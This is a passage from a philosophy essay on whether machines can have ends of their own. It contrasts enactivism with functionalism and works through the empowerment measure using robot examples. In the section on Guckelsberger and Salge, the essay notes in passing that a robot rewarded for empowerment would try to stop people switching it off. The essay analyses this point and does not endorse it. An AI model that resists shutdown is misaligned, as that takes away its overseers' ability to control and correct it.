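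This still doesn't explain why ceasing to exist should be *bad* for a cell. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it keeps melting and vaporising wax, but few people would say that a draught is bad for the flame. An enactivist can answer that the flame does nothing to protect itself. That answer relies heavily on adaptivity, but engineers can build machines that regulate themselves. Barrett complains that enactivists have left the nature of value ambiguous, even after adding adaptivity and agency to the theory.

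### Empowerment

Perhaps the battery was just a poor choice of variable. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is a more promising one. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent will sense later:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{\hat a} p(\hat a)\,p(s' \mid s,\hat a)}$$

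Here $s$ is what the agent senses now, $a$ is its action and $s'$ is what it senses next. The sum is the mutual information between the action and the next sensor reading, which is how much one could learn about the action from that reading. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. This maximum defines the agent's potential influence and is not a rule for choosing actions.

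If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Take a robot that can move in four directions or stay where it is:

| Situation | Different readings it can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Dead end, where it can only stay or back out | 2 | 1 bit |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

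Noise reduces empowerment. If the robot in the dead end got the wrong one of its two outcomes 10% of the time, its empowerment would fall from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. Poor sensors also reduce it, because five places that look identical to the robot count as one.

An RL agent's reward at each step could be its empowerment. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the open floor would then be worth 23.2, staying in the dead end 10, and being off 0. According to *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), empowerment depends only on how the agent and its environment interact, so nobody needs to specify a reward. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani found that an agent seeking empowerment in a simulated world without noise restructured its surroundings in ways that reflected its own body. They regard empowerment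 as one of several motivations such an agent might need.

Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment meets both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent has to interact with the world to get the energy and materials it needs.
2. An agent with zero empowerment can't do this, so it will eventually fall apart unless something else rescues it.
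3. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero is therefore maintaining its own ability to maintain itself, which is the circular organisation that the first requirement demands.
4. Because empowerment comes in degrees, it also allows the agent to notice when its prospects are getting worse and to respond, as adaptivity requires.

They prefer empowerment to battery level because switching off a robot can leave its battery full but reduces its empowerment to zero. They note that a robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore try to stop people from switching it off.

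Guckelsberger and Salge say that seeking empowerment can only help an agent maintain a precarious existence it already has, not create one. They think an agent with such an existence would have genuine concern for its situation if Froese and Ziemke's theory is right. They also assume that a boundary between the agent and the world already exists, and they haven't shown that an agent seeking empowerment would produce that boundary itself.

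Zero empowerment isn't a very good definition of death either. Someone who faints can neither act nor sense for a few seconds, so her empowerment over that time is zero. But her body keeps maintaining itself, and she wakes up without help. To an enactivist, this is the important difference between her and a robot that is switched off.

Depending on the engineer's choices, an agent rewarded for empowerment may also fail to maintain itself. The can-collecting robot, which senses only its battery level, has an empowerment of 1 bit over one step when the battery is low, because it can choose whether the next reading is low or high. When the battery is high, it usually stays high even if the robot searches, so the robot's action has little effect on the next reading and its empowerment is only about 0.11 bits. An agent with this reward would run its battery down and then wait on a low charge indefinitely.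 More sensors or a longer time span could correct this, but an engineer would have to choose those too.

Empowerment also fails the reversed-reward test. If the reward is *minus* empowerment, the open floor is worth −23.2, the dead end −10 and being off 0, so the robot will switch itself off if it can. The designer still decides that more influence is better than less, although a reward for empowerment depends less on the designer's knowledge than a reward for cans, because nobody has to list good and bad outcomes.

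### What an enactivist would accept

An enactivist would call a machine autonomous only if its activity produced and repaired the parts that carry out that activity, so that the machine would cease to exist if the activity stopped. The machine would also have to regulate how close it comes to that point. If it had a reward rule, the rule could still be wrong, but it could be judged against what the machine itself needs to keep existing.

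The robot EcoBot-II gets its power from microbes that digest biomass on board, but only the microbes have a metabolism. The robot's builders suggest calling it a symbiosis of microbe and robot, and Froese and Ziemke agree.

Other machines come closer to the second requirement. Froese and Ziemke describe simulated robots that Di Paolo evolved to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a certain range. Whenever a neuron left its range, a rule changed its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, so that they steered away from lights. This pushed neurons out of range and so changed their connections, and some of the robots learned to approach lights again.

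The recovery depended on evolution happening to link stable neurons with approaching lights. Froese and Ziemke point out that a controller could also evolve whose neurons became stable again without the robot returning to the light. The acceptable range was also imposed from outside the robot, and they say the same about any limit that a designer imposes indirectly through an evolutionary algorithm. A search that discarded every robot with a reversed battery reward would therefore not satisfy them, even though no engineer had chosen the reward's sign.

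They call the first requirement the hard problem of enactive AI. They propose designing conditions in which an agent can form itself, instead of designing the agent. They include both simplified chemistry and computer models in this research. They report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

### Whether origin or material matters

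Functionalists think something is a goal or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, such as what causes it and what it leads the system to do. On this view, a robot that protects itself, learns from its mistakes and weighs its safety against its other aims could have ends of its own, whether it is made of cells or steel. It also wouldn't matter whether evolution, a search or an engineer produced its reward rule.

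The enactivists Froese and Ziemke require a certain kind of organisation, not a particular material, and they suggest that metabolism may be only one example of it. They also say that we can tell whether a system is living from its present organisation, without knowing its history or function. By that standard, a cell that an engineer assembled molecule by molecule would have the same norms as an identical natural cell.

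Froese and Ziemke also require that the designer of an enactive agent have no direct influence on it, which seems to make the agent's origin matter. The most charitable reading is that they mean this as a practical restriction, because they doubt that anyone can build a self-producing system from the outside. If an engineer built one, I don't see how Froese and Ziemke could consistently deny that it had its own norms.

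The main disagreement is about whether an agent's existence has to be precarious for it to be autonomous. Suppose two robots behave alike and revise their aims for the same reasons, but one has to rebuild its body constantly and the other has a body that lasts for centuries. An enactivist would say that only the first has anything at stake. A functionalist can reply that it would be strange if replacing a robot's fragile parts with durable ones took away its ends. I find the functionalist more persuasive if autonomy means being able to revise one's ends, though enactivists have a better case if the question is how anything could matter to a system at all.

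The ability to maintain oneself and the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing can occur separately. A bacterium maintains itself but can't consider whether sugar is worth pursuing. A hunger striker can decide that a political cause matters more than her own survival, and people usually regard that as an exercise of autonomy.
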